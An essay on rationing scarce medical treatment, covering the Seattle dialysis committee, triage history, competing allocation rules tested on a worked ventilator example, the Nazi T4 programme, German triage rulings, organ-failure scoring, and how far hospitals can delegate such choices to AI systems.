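# Whether an AI Should Decide Who Is Saved When Not Everyone Can Be

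## What is decided when lives are ranked

Hospitals sometimes have fewer organs, ventilators or intensive-care beds than patients who will die without one. Who gets treated has usually been decided by a doctor at the bedside, a committee, or a rule written in advance. Computers now do part of this work. Whether they should do more depends largely on which part, because choosing among patients involves several decisions. Most of these decisions can be seen in Seattle in the early 1960s, when seven citizens had to choose among patients without a computer.

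### The Seattle committee

Before 1960, permanent kidney failure was almost always fatal. Dialysis machines could already clean a patient's blood, but each connection to the machine destroyed an artery and a vein, so doctors reserved dialysis for people whose kidneys would recover after a few sessions. Belding Scribner, a kidney specialist at the University of Washington, solved this problem with a U-shaped Teflon tube that stayed in the patient's arm and let staff attach the machine repeatedly. *What Scribner Wrought* (Sanford, 2010) recounts that Scribner's first patient, a dying machinist called Clyde Shields, lived eleven more years.

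The Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in January 1962 with three machines and room for about nine patients. Alexander (1962), whose article in *Life* made the center famous, estimated that about 100,000 Americans died of this kind of kidney failure each year and that the new treatment suited one in 50 of them. That is about 2,000 people a year, but the center's two-year trial had only ten places, each costing $15,000 a year.

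The centre chose patients in two stages. A board of physicians first removed the candidates it thought medically or psychiatrically unsuitable. Seven unpaid, anonymous citizens then chose among the rest, whom they knew only by number. The seven were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. The doctors advised them to turn away children and anyone over 45, but gave no other guidelines. "We really dumped it on them," one of the doctors admitted. The members added a rule that only residents of Washington state could apply, since state taxes had paid for the research. They also listed the facts they would weigh: age, sex, marital status, number of dependants, income, net worth, emotional stability, education, occupation, past performance, future potential, and who would vouch for the patient.

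Alexander published a reconstruction of one meeting based on the members' memories. They had two places for five candidates. The housewife thought a chemist and an accountant had the best education. The banker suggested ruling out the same two men because they had money, and the lawyer added that their deaths would not make their families a burden on anyone. The state official objected that this punished people for saving. The surgeon was impressed that a small businessman was active in his church. The labour leader tried to work out which of two widows would find it easier to remarry. They picked the businessman and an aircraft worker with six children. Alexander drily advised future candidates to father a great many children, throw away their money, and fall ill when few others were dying of the same disease.

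That talk caused the damage because it let readers see the members' reasons, which were the tastes of seven respectable people. Nothing in the article suggests that the members were corrupt or careless, and several of them doubted that they had any right to choose. Sanford quotes a 1967 law review article by David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier, who accused the committee of applying a "middle-class suburban value system" under which a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys would have stood no chance. A 1965 NBC documentary also reported that the centre expected patients to guarantee $10,000 a year for three years.

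The committee kept selecting patients despite the bad press. It stopped in 1971 because state funds, private insurance and donations had grown large enough to pay for every medically eligible patient whom doctors referred. Federal coverage followed in 1972. The criticism did change what later planners were willing to defend in public.

### Triage, rationing and rules

Scribner (2002) overstated the similarity when he later compared the committee to medical officers sorting the wounded in war, though he acknowledged that its members relied on their shared social values rather than the need to return soldiers to battle.

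Triage is the sorting of patients by how soon, or whether, they get treatment when care cannot reach all of them at once. The word comes from the French *trier*, to sort, and was once used for sorting wool and coffee. Historians usually trace the practice to Dominique-Jean Larrey, Napoleon's chief surgeon, although Winslow (1995), in *Triage*, found no record of Larrey using the word. It entered British and American military medicine only in the First World War. When Larrey joined the Army of the Rhine in 1792, armies left their wounded where they fell until the fighting ended, often for 24 to 36 hours. Turner and Shah (2024), in *Dominique-Jean Larrey (1766-1842)*, credit his horse-drawn "flying ambulances" with cutting the wait to about an hour. At the field hospital he treated the most dangerously wounded first, "without regard to rank or distinction". He seems to have applied this rule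 even to a colleague who came to his ambulance with a slight wound. According to a memoir in *Observations on Man in Health and Disease*, Larrey told the man that there was room and straw only for bad cases and directed him to a stable.

Iserson and Moskop (2007), in *Triage in Medicine, Part I*, set three conditions for triage in the strict sense. Resources must be at least modestly scarce, a health worker must assess each patient, and that worker must follow an established plan, usually an algorithm or a set of criteria. The lay committee in Seattle met only the first condition, because it examined nobody and had no plan. Software that reads a patient's message and assigns it an urgency has a plan, but there may be no health worker assessing the patient.

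Rationing means withholding a beneficial treatment from some people because there is too little of it or too little money to pay for it. It can go on for years without an emergency. A dialysis programme in the Western Cape of South Africa cannot afford to keep patients on dialysis indefinitely, so it accepts people mainly on their suitability for a later kidney transplant. *Use of the ‘Accountability for Reasonableness’ Approach to Improve Fairness* describes how doctors, patients, lawyers, ethicists and laypeople drafted three tiers of priority, with a route of appeal, and how the provincial health department adopted them as policy.

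Those tiers are an allocation rule, a stated principle for deciding who gets a scarce treatment. The Seattle members had a list of facts but no such rule, so they had no guidance on whether a man's savings counted for or against him. The banker could therefore hold two candidates' prosperity against them, when another member might have admired it.

A priority score is a number that sets a patient's place in the queue. American emergency departments use a coarse one, the Emergency Severity Index. A triage nurse assigns the most acutely ill patients to level 1 or 2 and sorts the rest into levels 3 to 5 by how many resources each is likely to need. The score is the result of applying a rule, and is easily mistaken for the rule itself. Telling a patient that she is a 4 explains little about why she is still waiting unless she also knows what the score measures and why the hospital thinks that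 should decide who waits.

### Need, gain and worth

"Who is worth saving?" combines three questions: who needs treatment most, who would gain most from it, and whose life has more value. Military medicine has acted on each of these at one time or another and called the result triage.

Larrey ranked patients by need. In 1846 the British naval surgeon John Wilson also considered who would benefit from treatment. He said surgeons should put off both the lightly hurt and the men who would probably die anyway, and concentrate on those whom prompt treatment was likely to save. Under a First World War surgical manual that Iserson and Moskop quote, even a man in urgent need of surgery might have to wait if surgeons could use the same time to treat a dozen others in nearly as much danger. In 1943, when the first small shipment of penicillin reached North Africa, American military doctors gave it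 to soldiers with gonorrhoea rather than to those with infected wounds, because the men with gonorrhoea could return to duty sooner. The wounded men surely needed it more, but the army was choosing by usefulness to the war.

Selection by worth means choosing people by a judgement of their value as persons or to society, rather than by their need or their chance of benefiting. Official guidance has mostly turned against it. In 2009 an ethics subcommittee advising the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention drafted guidance on allocating ventilators in an influenza pandemic. According to Sanford, the subcommittee drew on the uproar over Seattle and rejected a person's overall worth to society as a criterion. It did not reject priority for health workers and others essential to the response, though it called the idea "highly controversial". The argument for this priority is that saving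 a nurse will save her future patients, so it requires evidence that she would be back at work in time to do so. It does not imply that her life matters more than a shop assistant's.

The three judgements are distinct in principle, but in Seattle they influenced one another, mostly through predictions of who would do well. In a passage that appears in Healio's *Seattle nephrologist and dialysis pioneer Christopher R. Blagg, MD, FRCP, dies* (2022), Blagg, a former director of the centre, wrote that candidates had to be "stable, emotionally mature" and willing to cooperate with the diet, as well as meet criteria for kidney function and blood pressure. When the surgeon on the lay committee praised the businessman's church work as a sign of character, the housewife immediately treated it as a medical advantage, because it would help him conform to the treatment. In London the dialysis pioneer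 Stanley Shaldon thought the best candidates had a stable marriage, a home of their own, private transport and a sufficient income, according to the *Harveian Oration 2025*.

Some of this may be accurate as prediction, since a patient with a car probably does miss fewer sessions. But a forecast based on such facts will favour better-off patients even if nobody intends it, whether it comes from a committee or a computer model.

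The US organ-allocation network roughly keeps to medical facts because it considers social worth a matter of opinion or luck. *Should We Reject Donated Organs on Moral Grounds*, an interview study, disputes both reasons, arguing that a patient's medical prospects are often luck too and that some accounts of social worth might be as defensible as medical criteria. The point about luck seems correct. The claim about social worth is harder to accept, because later events can show that a survival estimate was wrong, but it is difficult to think of any event that would show that the accountant's life was worth less than the businessman's. Even with perfect survival estimates, though, medical facts can't settle how much survival should count relative to need.

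### Losing a place, or never having one

Patients go without treatment either because someone else took their place or because somebody ruled them out. The way to tell which is to ask whether the patient would be treated if one more machine arrived. The chemist and the accountant lost their places to other patients. The candidates whom the physicians' board was there to "weed out", in Alexander's phrase, had been ruled out and would not have been treated even with another machine.

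The difference affects what a rejection means for the patient. Someone who loses a place had a good claim, but another patient had a stronger one. Someone whom the board weeds out is told that the treatment is not for her, and more money or machines won't help her unless the board changes its verdict. The committee's lawyer told Alexander that the rejected patients would have died with or without the committee. That is true of them as a group, since most had to go without treatment, but not of any one patient, because the committee could have picked that patient.

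In practice, exclusions that seem to be about the patient often result from scarcity. The Seattle doctors gave medical reasons for refusing children, such as the terror of the procedure and doubts about growth on so strict a diet, but they also argued that a place for a child would mean turning away the head of a family. That second reason would not apply if there were enough machines. The housewife from Walla Walla was ruled out because her husband could not pay to move the family to Seattle, so she lacked money as much as a machine. In military triage, the standard category "expectant" covers people with little or no hope of survival *given the available medical resources*, so the same wound can be hopeless in one field hospital and treatable in another.

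Exclusion also draws less attention than ranking, though it can affect the outcome more. According to Alexander, the committee's entry rules raised each remaining candidate's odds from one in 50 to about one in four, before the committee made any of the comparisons that shocked her readers. Transplant centres still exclude before they rank. A selection committee decides who may join the waiting list, and even a fair allocation formula can't help a patient who isn't on it. *Guiding ethical principles in transplant candidate selection committees* reports concern that centres follow their own practices and reach different decisions.

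### How much a hospital can hand over

Seven people around a table can take an hour and a half over two places. Ventilators don't allow that. As *What if some patients are more “important” than others?* points out, those decisions fall due within hours and now and then within minutes. Speed is one reason to consider delegation, which means giving a system part or all of a decision. Suppose an intensive-care unit has one free bed and three patients who need it. The hospital could delegate to four different degrees:

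- The system informs. A screen shows the doctor each patient's estimated chance of survival next to the blood results, and she makes of it what she will. Seattle's doctors did the same by hand when they told the committee how long each patient would probably live without treatment. The housewife said that this affected the members' thinking "a good deal".
- The system ranks. It puts the three patients in order under a rule, and staff work from the list. Kidney exchanges, which arrange swaps among patients whose willing donors do not match them, already use software much like this. Quartz's *How AI changed organ donation in the US* (2018) describes algorithms that compare all the possible transplants in a pool at once. A committee set the weights: the hardest patients to match come first, and time on the list, childhood and having once donated an organ also count.
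- The system recommends by default. It proposes one patient, and that patient gets the bed unless somebody objects. Staff keep an override, the power to set aside the system's ranking in a particular case, but they have to act in order to use it. An emergency department would be working this way if software filled in each patient's urgency level and the nurse could change it.
- The system acts alone, and nobody reviews the result. This can happen well away from the intensive-care unit. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, writes of urgency software in nurse lines and patient portals whose first estimate can send a person to self-care or leave her message unseen in an inbox. For as long as no clinician opens that message, the software has made the decision.

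Quartz insisted in 2018 that machines do not decide which kidneys go where, because people set the criteria. That is right about the rule but less so about the individual patient, because which stranger's kidney a patient is offered depends on a search through the possible combinations. Software does this search because no doctor can do it as well.

"AI" here covers three kinds of system, any of which a hospital could use at any of the four degrees. Hospitals tend to avoid the term for kidney matching, partly because people stop calling a technology AI once it is familiar. The oldest kind is the fixed formula, in which people choose every factor and weight, and a patient's relatives could in principle check the sum by hand. With a model trained on records, people choose the past cases and the outcome to predict, such as death within 30 days, and a computer finds the weights that fit best.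 Nobody decides how much a previous admission should count, and with a complicated model it may be hard to find out. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns from enormous quantities of text to produce more text. If asked which of two patients should have the bed, it can give an answer with reasons, even if nobody has written it a rule for allocating beds or told it which outcome to predict. Its answer may change with the wording of the question, so finding out which patients it favours requires testing it on many cases and counting the results.

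## Rules for choosing who is treated first

Any system that ranks patients follows an allocation rule, even if nobody wrote it down. Philosophers and doctors have argued over which rule to use since a Seattle committee chose who would receive dialysis in the 1960s. Their disagreements are easiest to follow in a case small enough to work out by hand.

Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator and three patients who need it. B arrived first.

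| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25 | 70 | 45 |
| Chance of survival with the ventilator | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Chance of survival without it | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Gain in survival | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| Years ahead, if the patient survives | 55 | 12 | 30 |
| Expected life-years gained | 22 | 2.4 | 19.5 |

The gain in survival is the chance of surviving with the ventilator minus the chance without it. Multiplying this gain by the years ahead gives the expected life-years gained, which is the average number of extra years of life the ventilator would produce. No hospital has figures this precise, but even if doctors agreed on every number in the table, they could still disagree about who should get the ventilator.

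Giving C the ventilator saves the most lives. On average, 1.40 of the three patients survive if C gets it, 1.15 if A does, and 0.95 if B does. B has the best chance of surviving on the ventilator but would probably live without it. A unit that always picked the patient most likely to survive on the ventilator would see more of its ventilated patients go home but would lose more patients overall. Anyone who picks B in order to save lives has therefore made a mistake that can be shown with arithmetic, but the other disagreements are harder to settle.

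### Urgency and gain in survival

In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) assess eight simple rules and identify two kinds of fault. A rule is insufficient if it ignores something that matters, though it can still be useful in combination with others. It is flawed if it takes into account something that doesn't matter, which makes any combination that includes it flawed too.

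Under the "most urgent first" rule, the ventilator goes to whoever would fare worst without it. That is C, whose chance of surviving without it is 0.05, compared with 0.1 for A. One reason for the rule is the strong feeling that one must rescue a person who is about to die. A better reason is that healthier patients may recover unaided or get treatment later, so the sickest patient usually has the most to lose by waiting.

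Ranking patients by urgency ignores how much the treatment will help them. C would still come first if the ventilator raised C's chance only from 0.05 to 0.06. Persad and colleagues have a deeper objection, which concerns shortages that never end. Suppose a surgeon passes over a woman with slowly progressing liver disease because another patient is sicker today. Next year she will be as sick as that patient is now, and saving her then will mean passing over somebody else. They conclude that the rule is flawed because who is sickest when a liver arrives is a matter of timing. The rule also rewards cheating, and some American transplant centres have misrepresented their patients' condition to get them organs sooner.

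This is convincing for livers but much less so for an emergency department on an ordinary night, where the staff will see everyone by morning and a patient with a sprained wrist loses little by waiting. Ventilators in a pandemic fall somewhere between, because the shortage will end but A may die before it does.

Choosing by gain in survival also puts C first, by a wider margin. This rule saves the most lives when each patient would use the machine for about the same time. It also counts every life once, so nobody has to judge whose life is longer or better. The strongest objection is that it ignores how long each person has lived and how many more years each could gain. Persad and colleagues describe a choice between one 20-year-old, who might live another 60 years, and three 70-year-olds, who might each live another ten. Saving the 20-year-old would save fewer people but twice as many years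 of life. Persad and colleagues think the right choice is unclear, though they hold that, other things being equal, one should save five lives rather than one.

### Whether the numbers count

The philosopher John Taurek denied that a rescuer should save the larger group simply because it is larger. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), he imagined a supply of a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. Taurek would toss a coin, because no one suffers five deaths. Each of the six stands to lose one life, he argued, and that loss is as bad for the one as for any of the five. He thought that adding the five losses together treats people like valuable objects in a burning house, where a rescuer sensibly carries out as many as possible.

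Derek Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that an outcome can be worse because more people suffer in it, even though no one person suffers the total. Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon later developed an answer that tries to avoid totals. Suppose a rescuer can save only one of two people. Their claims balance, and a coin toss is fair. Now add a third person, who can be saved together with one of them. If the rescuer still tosses the coin, the third person's presence has made no difference to what she does, and he can fairly complain that she has ignored him. To give his life the same weight as everyone else's, she has to let it break the tie.

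Some philosophers think the tie-breaking argument still adds up losses, because the extra person breaks the tie only in combination with the person beside him. They propose a weighted lottery in which each of the six people contributes an equal share, so the group of five has five chances in six of being saved. On average that saves 4.3 people, compared with three for Taurek's coin toss and five for always saving the larger group. Taurek's position therefore means two more deaths on average than always saving the larger group, which is a lot to accept for a claim about how losses combine. The tie-breaking argument seems the better one, at least when everyone on both sides stands to lose the same thing.

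Doctors sometimes have to choose between saving one patient and saving several. In 2009, American organ rules allowed one patient to receive a heart, lungs and liver that could have saved three people, which Persad and colleagues considered the rules' most dramatic failing. In intensive care, a patient who needs a ventilator for three weeks may take the place of three who need it for one week each.

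The choice among A, B and C is different because only one of them can get the ventilator, so there are no groups to compare. A doctor who agreed with Taurek could still compare the patients one at a time and find that C would lose the largest chance of living without it. Choosing by gain in survival therefore doesn't require adding up lives, although most people who favour the rule do so because it saves more lives.

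### Counting years and adjusting them

Choosing by life-years gives the ventilator to A, who has 22 expected years, slightly more than C's 19.5. The argument for this rule is that if another year of life is worth having, more years are worth more. The result depends heavily on how well doctors can predict survival. If A's chance with the ventilator were 0.45 instead of 0.5, A's figure would fall to 19.25 and C would get the ventilator.

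A more basic objection is that this rule adds up years without regard to who gets them. It puts a 60-year-old who would gain 20 years ahead of a 20-year-old who would gain 15, though many people would think the 20-year-old had the stronger claim.

Health economists usually also adjust the years for quality. A quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, is a year of life multiplied by a number for the person's state of health, where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead. When Persad and colleagues wrote, the British health service's measure gave moderately impaired mobility a value of 0.85, so ten years in that condition counted as eight and a half in full health.

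Alan Williams, a British health economist, was the best-known advocate of QALYs. In *Economics of Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting* (1985) he compared treatments by cost per QALY, which he put at about £700 for a pacemaker and £14,000 for hospital dialysis. His case rested on the fixed budget. If a health service spends £14,000 on one QALY, it gives up the 20 that the same money would have bought elsewhere. Other patients lose those years whether or not anyone counts them, though nobody may know who those patients are.

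In his reply, *QALYfying the Value of Life* (1987), the philosopher John Harris mainly objected that disabled people suffer twice. They have the disability, and then the scoring system counts their remaining years as worth less and puts them lower in the queue for life-saving treatment.

The ventilator case shows how this can happen. Suppose A has moderately impaired mobility, A's survival chances and life expectancy stay the same, and C would return to full health. Multiplying A's 22 years by 0.85 gives 18.7, which is less than C's 19.5, so C gets the ventilator and A probably dies. A is passed over because of difficulty walking, which has nothing to do with how well the ventilator would work.

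Harris held that everyone who wants to go on living has an equal claim to do so, however long or healthy their life will be. Persad and colleagues add that someone who has adapted to a wheelchair may reasonably value another year as much as anyone else. They also point out that people can be treated very unequally even when the QALY totals are equal. When Oregon first used QALYs to decide what its public insurance for poor people would cover, it had to compare treating a few cases of appendicitis with capping many teeth. Capping enough teeth produces as many QALYs as saving a life from appendicitis.

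Williams and Harris were partly arguing about different decisions. A government choosing whether to fund pacemakers or dialysis has to compare different kinds of benefit, so it needs a common measure. A doctor with one ventilator does not have to make that comparison, because all three patients face death. Harris has the stronger argument about the doctor's decision. Counting life-years without adjusting for quality would give the ventilator back to A, but it would not fully answer his objection, because some disabilities also shorten life.

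### Youngest first

A also comes first under a youngest-first rule, but for a different reason. The life-years rule is based on the time a patient has ahead, while youngest first gives priority to whoever has lived the least time so far. The two rules give different results if A has another disease that leaves only five years to live. A's expected gain then drops to two years, less than even B's, but A is still the youngest.

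The argument for treating younger patients first is that dying at 25 is a greater misfortune than dying at 70, because the younger person has missed most of a life. Williams later came to a similar view and proposed giving more weight to people who, without help, would fall well short of a normal lifespan, a standard he called a "fair innings".

A strict youngest-first rule puts a newborn ahead of everybody else. Persad and colleagues think this is wrong because most people consider the death of a 20-year-old woman worse than that of a two-month-old girl. Their proposal, the complete lives system, combines youth with prognosis, the number of lives saved and a lottery between roughly equal candidates. In a public health emergency, it also allows priority for people needed to save others. People between about 15 and 40 get the best chance of treatment, and the chance gets lower the further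 someone is from that range.

They defend giving infants lower priority than adolescents by arguing that adolescents have formed plans and received years of education and care, all of which death would waste. This is the weakest part of the proposal. If wasted investment matters, adolescents whose education cost more would seem to deserve higher priority. They anticipate this objection and insist that poor adolescents must rank equally with rich ones, because what counts is the care that people ought to have received by a given age. That avoids the unfair result, but priority then no longer depends on the investment actually made.

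Older patients have a different complaint, that the system discriminates against them. Persad and colleagues reply that age differs from race or sex because everyone passes through every age, so a 65-year-old who loses out now was once 25. This reply works well for people who live their whole lives under the rule, but less well for B, who had no such priority at 25 and would now only be disadvantaged by it.

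### Queues and lotteries

First come, first served picks B. It requires almost no information, and it spares doctors from taking a machine away from a patient already using it, which many of them find far harder than not starting treatment. The American Thoracic Society, a body of lung and intensive-care specialists, once defended the rule as a "natural lottery".

A queue works poorly as a lottery, though, because people can influence their place in it. Those who reach the hospital first tend to be well informed, have transport, and have nobody to look after at home. Wealthy Americans have joined several transplant waiting lists at once. Persad and colleagues therefore call the rule flawed in practice. If B arrived first because B lives in a wealthy district near the hospital, the rule gives B priority because of where B lives.

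A real lottery would give each of the three patients one chance in three, and nobody could improve their odds through bribery or persuasion. It suits the belief, which Harris set out in *The Value of Life* (1985), that each person's wish to stay alive deserves the same respect. The strongest objection is that a lottery ignores differences that almost everybody thinks important. Someone who can gain four months has the same chance as someone who can gain 40 years. In the ventilator case, an average of 1.17 patients survive if lots are drawn and 1.40 if C gets the machine, so a lottery would lead to about 23 more deaths over a hundred such cases.

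The early debate about dialysis was mainly about how much a lottery should decide. In *The Allocation of Exotic Medical Lifesaving Therapy* (1969), Nicholas Rescher proposed that hospitals first exclude patients whom the treatment was unlikely to help, then compare the rest by their medical prospects, family responsibilities, likely future contributions and past services. They would draw lots only among the finalists, where the differences were too small to trust. Rescher thought patients would find it easier to accept losing by chance.

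James Childress replied in *Who Shall Live When Not All Can Live?* (1970) that doctors should establish which patients have a reasonable prospect of benefiting medically, then choose among them at random. He argued that comparing people's social contributions reduces them to the roles they play, and that no committee has a common scale for comparing a mother with a scientist. Patients also need to trust that their doctor is not assessing their usefulness. For Childress, random choice expresses patients' equality and avoids telling those not chosen that somebody examined their lives and found them inferior. He also accepted a queue as a form of chance, but this is hard to defend given the evidence about who gets to the front.

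Childress's proposal depends heavily on where doctors draw the line for a reasonable prospect. A, B and C would presumably all qualify, and the lottery would then give them equal chances even though the ventilator does three times as much for C as for B. A lottery seems best suited to patients whose chances doctors cannot reliably tell apart, and computed scores may make that group look smaller than it is.

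### What arithmetic leaves open

B is treated first if the hospital goes by order of arrival or highest chance of survival, C if it goes by urgency or gain, and A if it goes by life-years or youth. Each patient comes first under two of the six rules, so counting the rules that favor each one gives a three-way tie.

Better calculation won't settle the choice between C and A. One way to score patients is to multiply each patient's gain in survival by their years ahead raised to some power *k*. If *k* is 0, the score is just the gain, and C wins. If *k* is 1, the score is expected life-years, and A wins. A overtakes C when *k* is about 0.8. More medical data would improve the estimates of gain and years, but it can't determine *k*, because *k* represents how much a longer future ought to count.

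Testing the rules on past cases cannot settle which one to use, because the programmer must first define the best result, and that definition determines which rule wins. If a computer ran each rule on ten thousand past cases, the test would favour gain in survival if "best" meant the fewest deaths, and life-years if it meant the most years lived. The test would only confirm that the winning rule does what it was meant to do.

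Computation is still useful here. It showed that choosing B in order to save lives was a mistake, and it can estimate what would be lost by using a lottery. It can also settle cases where every defensible rule puts the same patient first. Where defensible rules disagree, someone has to decide what matters and how much, by ranking or weighting the rules. Persad and colleagues don't claim that their complete lives system avoids this. They call it "not an algorithm, but a framework", and their curve of priority by age runs from "minimum" to "maximum" with no numbers in between.

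### Usefulness and worth

If people have to choose the values, they might choose usefulness to others. The ventilator table doesn't include this, so suppose that C makes influenza vaccine. Treating C first could then save people who are not in the hospital. Harris rejected many grounds for preferring one patient to another, but he accepted this one when others would clearly die without that patient.

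Persad and colleagues also accept giving priority to people for their usefulness, but only if they are hard to replace and useful in the emergency at hand. They note that funeral directors may be essential to public health during an influenza pandemic but have no special claim when only intensive-care beds are scarce. Influential groups may persuade others to give them priority they don't merit. Most legislators, for example, would probably consider themselves essential. Student exemptions from military service encouraged similar abuse.

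A related rule rewards past service, but for a different reason. Someone who donated a kidney made a serious sacrifice, so putting her first if she later needs one seems like a fair return. Rewarding healthy habits is more problematic because the hospital would have to investigate how people have lived, and such inquiries are slow, intrusive and humiliating.

Rescher went beyond these cases. He thought that society invests a scarce treatment in a patient and may consider the likely return. A hospital that reasons this way about every patient is selecting by worth. Later planners rejected this partly because of the embarrassment of the Seattle committee and, for a much graver reason, because of Germany's history.

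In the autumn of 1939 Hitler authorised doctors to kill patients whom they judged incurable. The programme later became known as T4, after its Berlin headquarters at Tiergartenstrasse 4. Psychiatric hospitals and homes received forms on which to report each patient's diagnosis and length of stay, but also the patient's race, whether anyone visited, and what work the patient did and how well. The headquarters sent copies to three psychiatrists, who marked each with a red plus sign for death or a blue minus sign for life. A senior psychiatrist then confirmed the verdict. The assessors usually did not meet the patients. One of them, Hermann Pfannmüller, assessed more than 2,000 forms in less than three weeks while also running a hospital. Between January 1940 and August 1941, staff at six killing centres gassed about 70,000 people. Doctors and nurses elsewhere went on killing patients by starvation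 and overdose until the end of the war.

T4 was not triage, because no other patient needed the victims' treatment in order to live, although officials did present the killings as a way to save money and free hospital beds. A supporter of Rescher could fairly say that refusing someone a ventilator that others also need to survive is very different from gassing her. The comparison matters because of the question on the form. Once officials ask how much a life is worth to others, they will look for something they can record, such as output at work, and disabled people and people with no visitors will be rated low.

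Assessors in the Nazi T4 programme used forms to choose which patients to kill. This made the killing quick and spared the assessors from seeing the people they condemned. But using forms was not what made T4 wrong, since transplant networks also rank patients from records. A psychiatrist who had interviewed all 70,000 victims would have had no more right to send them to their deaths.

### The German triage rulings

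When the COVID-19 pandemic began, Germany had no statute on triage, and doctors had only medical societies' recommendations, which were based on the probability of survival. People with severe disabilities complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, fearing that doctors would treat disability as a sign of a poor prognosis. The German constitution forbids putting anyone at a disadvantage because of disability, and on 16 December 2021 the Court ruled that the state had failed to protect the complainants. It told the legislature to act without delay.

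The Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of German disability organisations, summarises the Court's reasoning in *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts (BVerfG)*, published in April 2026. It says the Court accepted one criterion: the patient's current and short-term chance of surviving the acute illness with intensive care. Other illnesses could count only if they directly affected that chance. The Court also warned that doctors might associate disability in general with other illnesses, or assume that disabled patients recover badly.

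Parliament responded in December 2022 by adding section 5c to the Protection Against Infection Act. *Germany* (Library of Congress, 2025) describes the section, which covered only shortages of intensive care that a communicable disease had at least partly caused. Doctors had to decide solely by current and short-term probability of survival, and they could not count disability, age or frailty against a patient. Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care generally had to examine the patients independently and agree. The section also banned what German lawyers call ex-post triage, taking a machine from a patient already using it and giving it to someone else.

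This rule can be read in two ways, which give different results in the ventilator case. Read literally, it would have favored B, who had the highest probability of survival (0.8), although choosing B saves the fewest lives. If the law meant the chance of surviving *because of* intensive care, C would have come first. A would not have been chosen on either reading, because A's only advantages were youth and the years ahead. If B had already been on the ventilator when A and C arrived, the ban on ex-post triage would have kept B there. German law would then have followed first come, first served, even though survival is its only stated criterion.

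Fourteen doctors challenged the section with the support of the Marburger Bund, the doctors' union. They objected that it interfered with their freedom to practise their profession and choose treatments. The Court ruled in their favour on 23 September 2025 and published its order on 4 November. *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the notice in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the federal law gazette, states that section 5c is void and incompatible with the Basic Law's guarantee of occupational freedom.

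According to the Library of Congress, the Court held that telling doctors how to treat patients during triage restricts their occupational freedom, and that only a validly enacted law can justify such a restriction. Section 5c was invalid because the Basic Law gives the power to regulate triage to the sixteen states, not the federal parliament. Two of the eight judges dissented. The Court rejected the doctors' freedom of conscience claim because they had described their work only in general terms, without citing a specific treatment decision. Because the Court decided the case on jurisdiction, it did not rule on whether short-term survival is an acceptable criterion or whether a legislature may ban ex-post triage.

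The Ärztekammer Bremen's *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025), a statement from the medical chamber covering the home city of two complainants, welcomed the result. But Verfassungsblog's *Schutzpflicht mit 16 Adressaten* (2025) complained that the Court had blamed "the legislature" for inaction in 2021, then found four years later that this was not the legislature responsible. Federal and state commissioners for disabled people warned that a person's survival must not depend on where they live, as Deutschlandfunk reported in *Überleben eines Menschen darf nicht vom Wohnort abhängen* (2025).

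The 2025 order applies retroactively, so legally section 5c was never in force. The constitutional ban on disadvantaging disabled people remains, as does the duty to protect them that the Court laid down in 2021. According to the Library of Congress, the Court mentioned that the states could meet this duty by passing rules like those in section 5c, or the federal parliament could do so by requiring contracts between doctors and patients to protect against discrimination.

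So far the states have mostly tried to agree on a common text. The Senat von Berlin (2025), the city's government, said in November 2025 that it would work with the other states towards a uniform rule. In April 2026 the Deutscher Behindertenrat was still calling on the states to restore the ban on ex-post triage and to go further than section 5c by forbidding doctors to compare survival chances at all among patients who each have a real prospect of surviving with intensive care. A, B and C would then have equal claims, and the alliance does not explain how a doctor should choose among them. The state health ministers put a common approach to triage rules on the agenda of their June 2026 meeting, according to the Gesundheitsministerkonferenz's *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift* (2026). In any state without its own rule, a doctor with one ventilator and three patients has no statute to follow,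 only the constitutional ban and the medical societies' recommendations.

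## Predicting who will survive

The ventilator example gave each patient's chance of survival. A real hospital has to estimate those chances from patients' records, and several choices in how it does so affect who comes first.

Before anyone can turn the record of a 58-year-old woman with severe pneumonia into a priority score, someone has to choose the outcome to predict. Death in hospital, death within 30 days and years lived out of the next five are all reasonable choices, and they can rank the same patients differently. The designers then choose the inputs. They will probably include her creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, and they may leave out her postcode even if it improves the forecast.

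A statistician then fits a model to the records of past patients. Suppose it gives our patient a 32% chance of dying. That estimate affects her priority only once somebody sets a cut-off. If the cut-off for the top-priority group is 30%, she is excluded while a man at 29% is included, although no doctor could tell their risks apart.

### Organ failure scores in the pandemic

Most American hospitals planned to use SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, as their score for Covid-19. Intensive-care doctors led by Jean-Louis Vincent published it in 1996 to describe how sick a patient was from day to day. Experts agreed on its points among themselves instead of fitting them to data. Intensive-care units use it to track whether a patient is improving or deteriorating, as Mokhtari-Dizaji explains in *Forecasting Mortality*. SOFA gives 0 to 4 points for each of six systems (lungs, clotting,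 liver, circulation, brain and kidneys), so the total runs from 0 to 24. A 2025 revision, SOFA-2, keeps the same six systems.

Our patient might score 11: 3 points for her lungs, 2 for a low platelet count, none for her liver, 3 because she needs a drug to hold up her blood pressure, 1 for slight confusion and 2 for a creatinine of 2.5 milligrams per decilitre. The ventilator guidelines that New York State published in 2015 put patients who scored 8 to 11 in the middle group and those who scored above 11 in the lowest, which would get no ventilators while others were waiting. If her creatinine were 3.6, she would score 12 and fall into the lowest group. New York never put the plan into effect, but the method spread. *Ventilator Triage Policies During the COVID-19 Pandemic at U.S. Hospitals* (Antommaria et al., 2020) reports that 20 of the 26 hospital policies it examined used some version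 of SOFA.

SOFA predicted Covid deaths badly. Raschke and colleagues (2021) tested it on 675 patients with Covid pneumonia, using the score from just before each went on a ventilator. When a patient who died was compared with a randomly chosen survivor, the one who died had the higher score 59% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This is probably because most of the patients had the same problem, failing lungs, so their scores were close together. Age alone predicted better, at 66%, which is awkward for any planner who chose SOFA to avoid ranking people by age.

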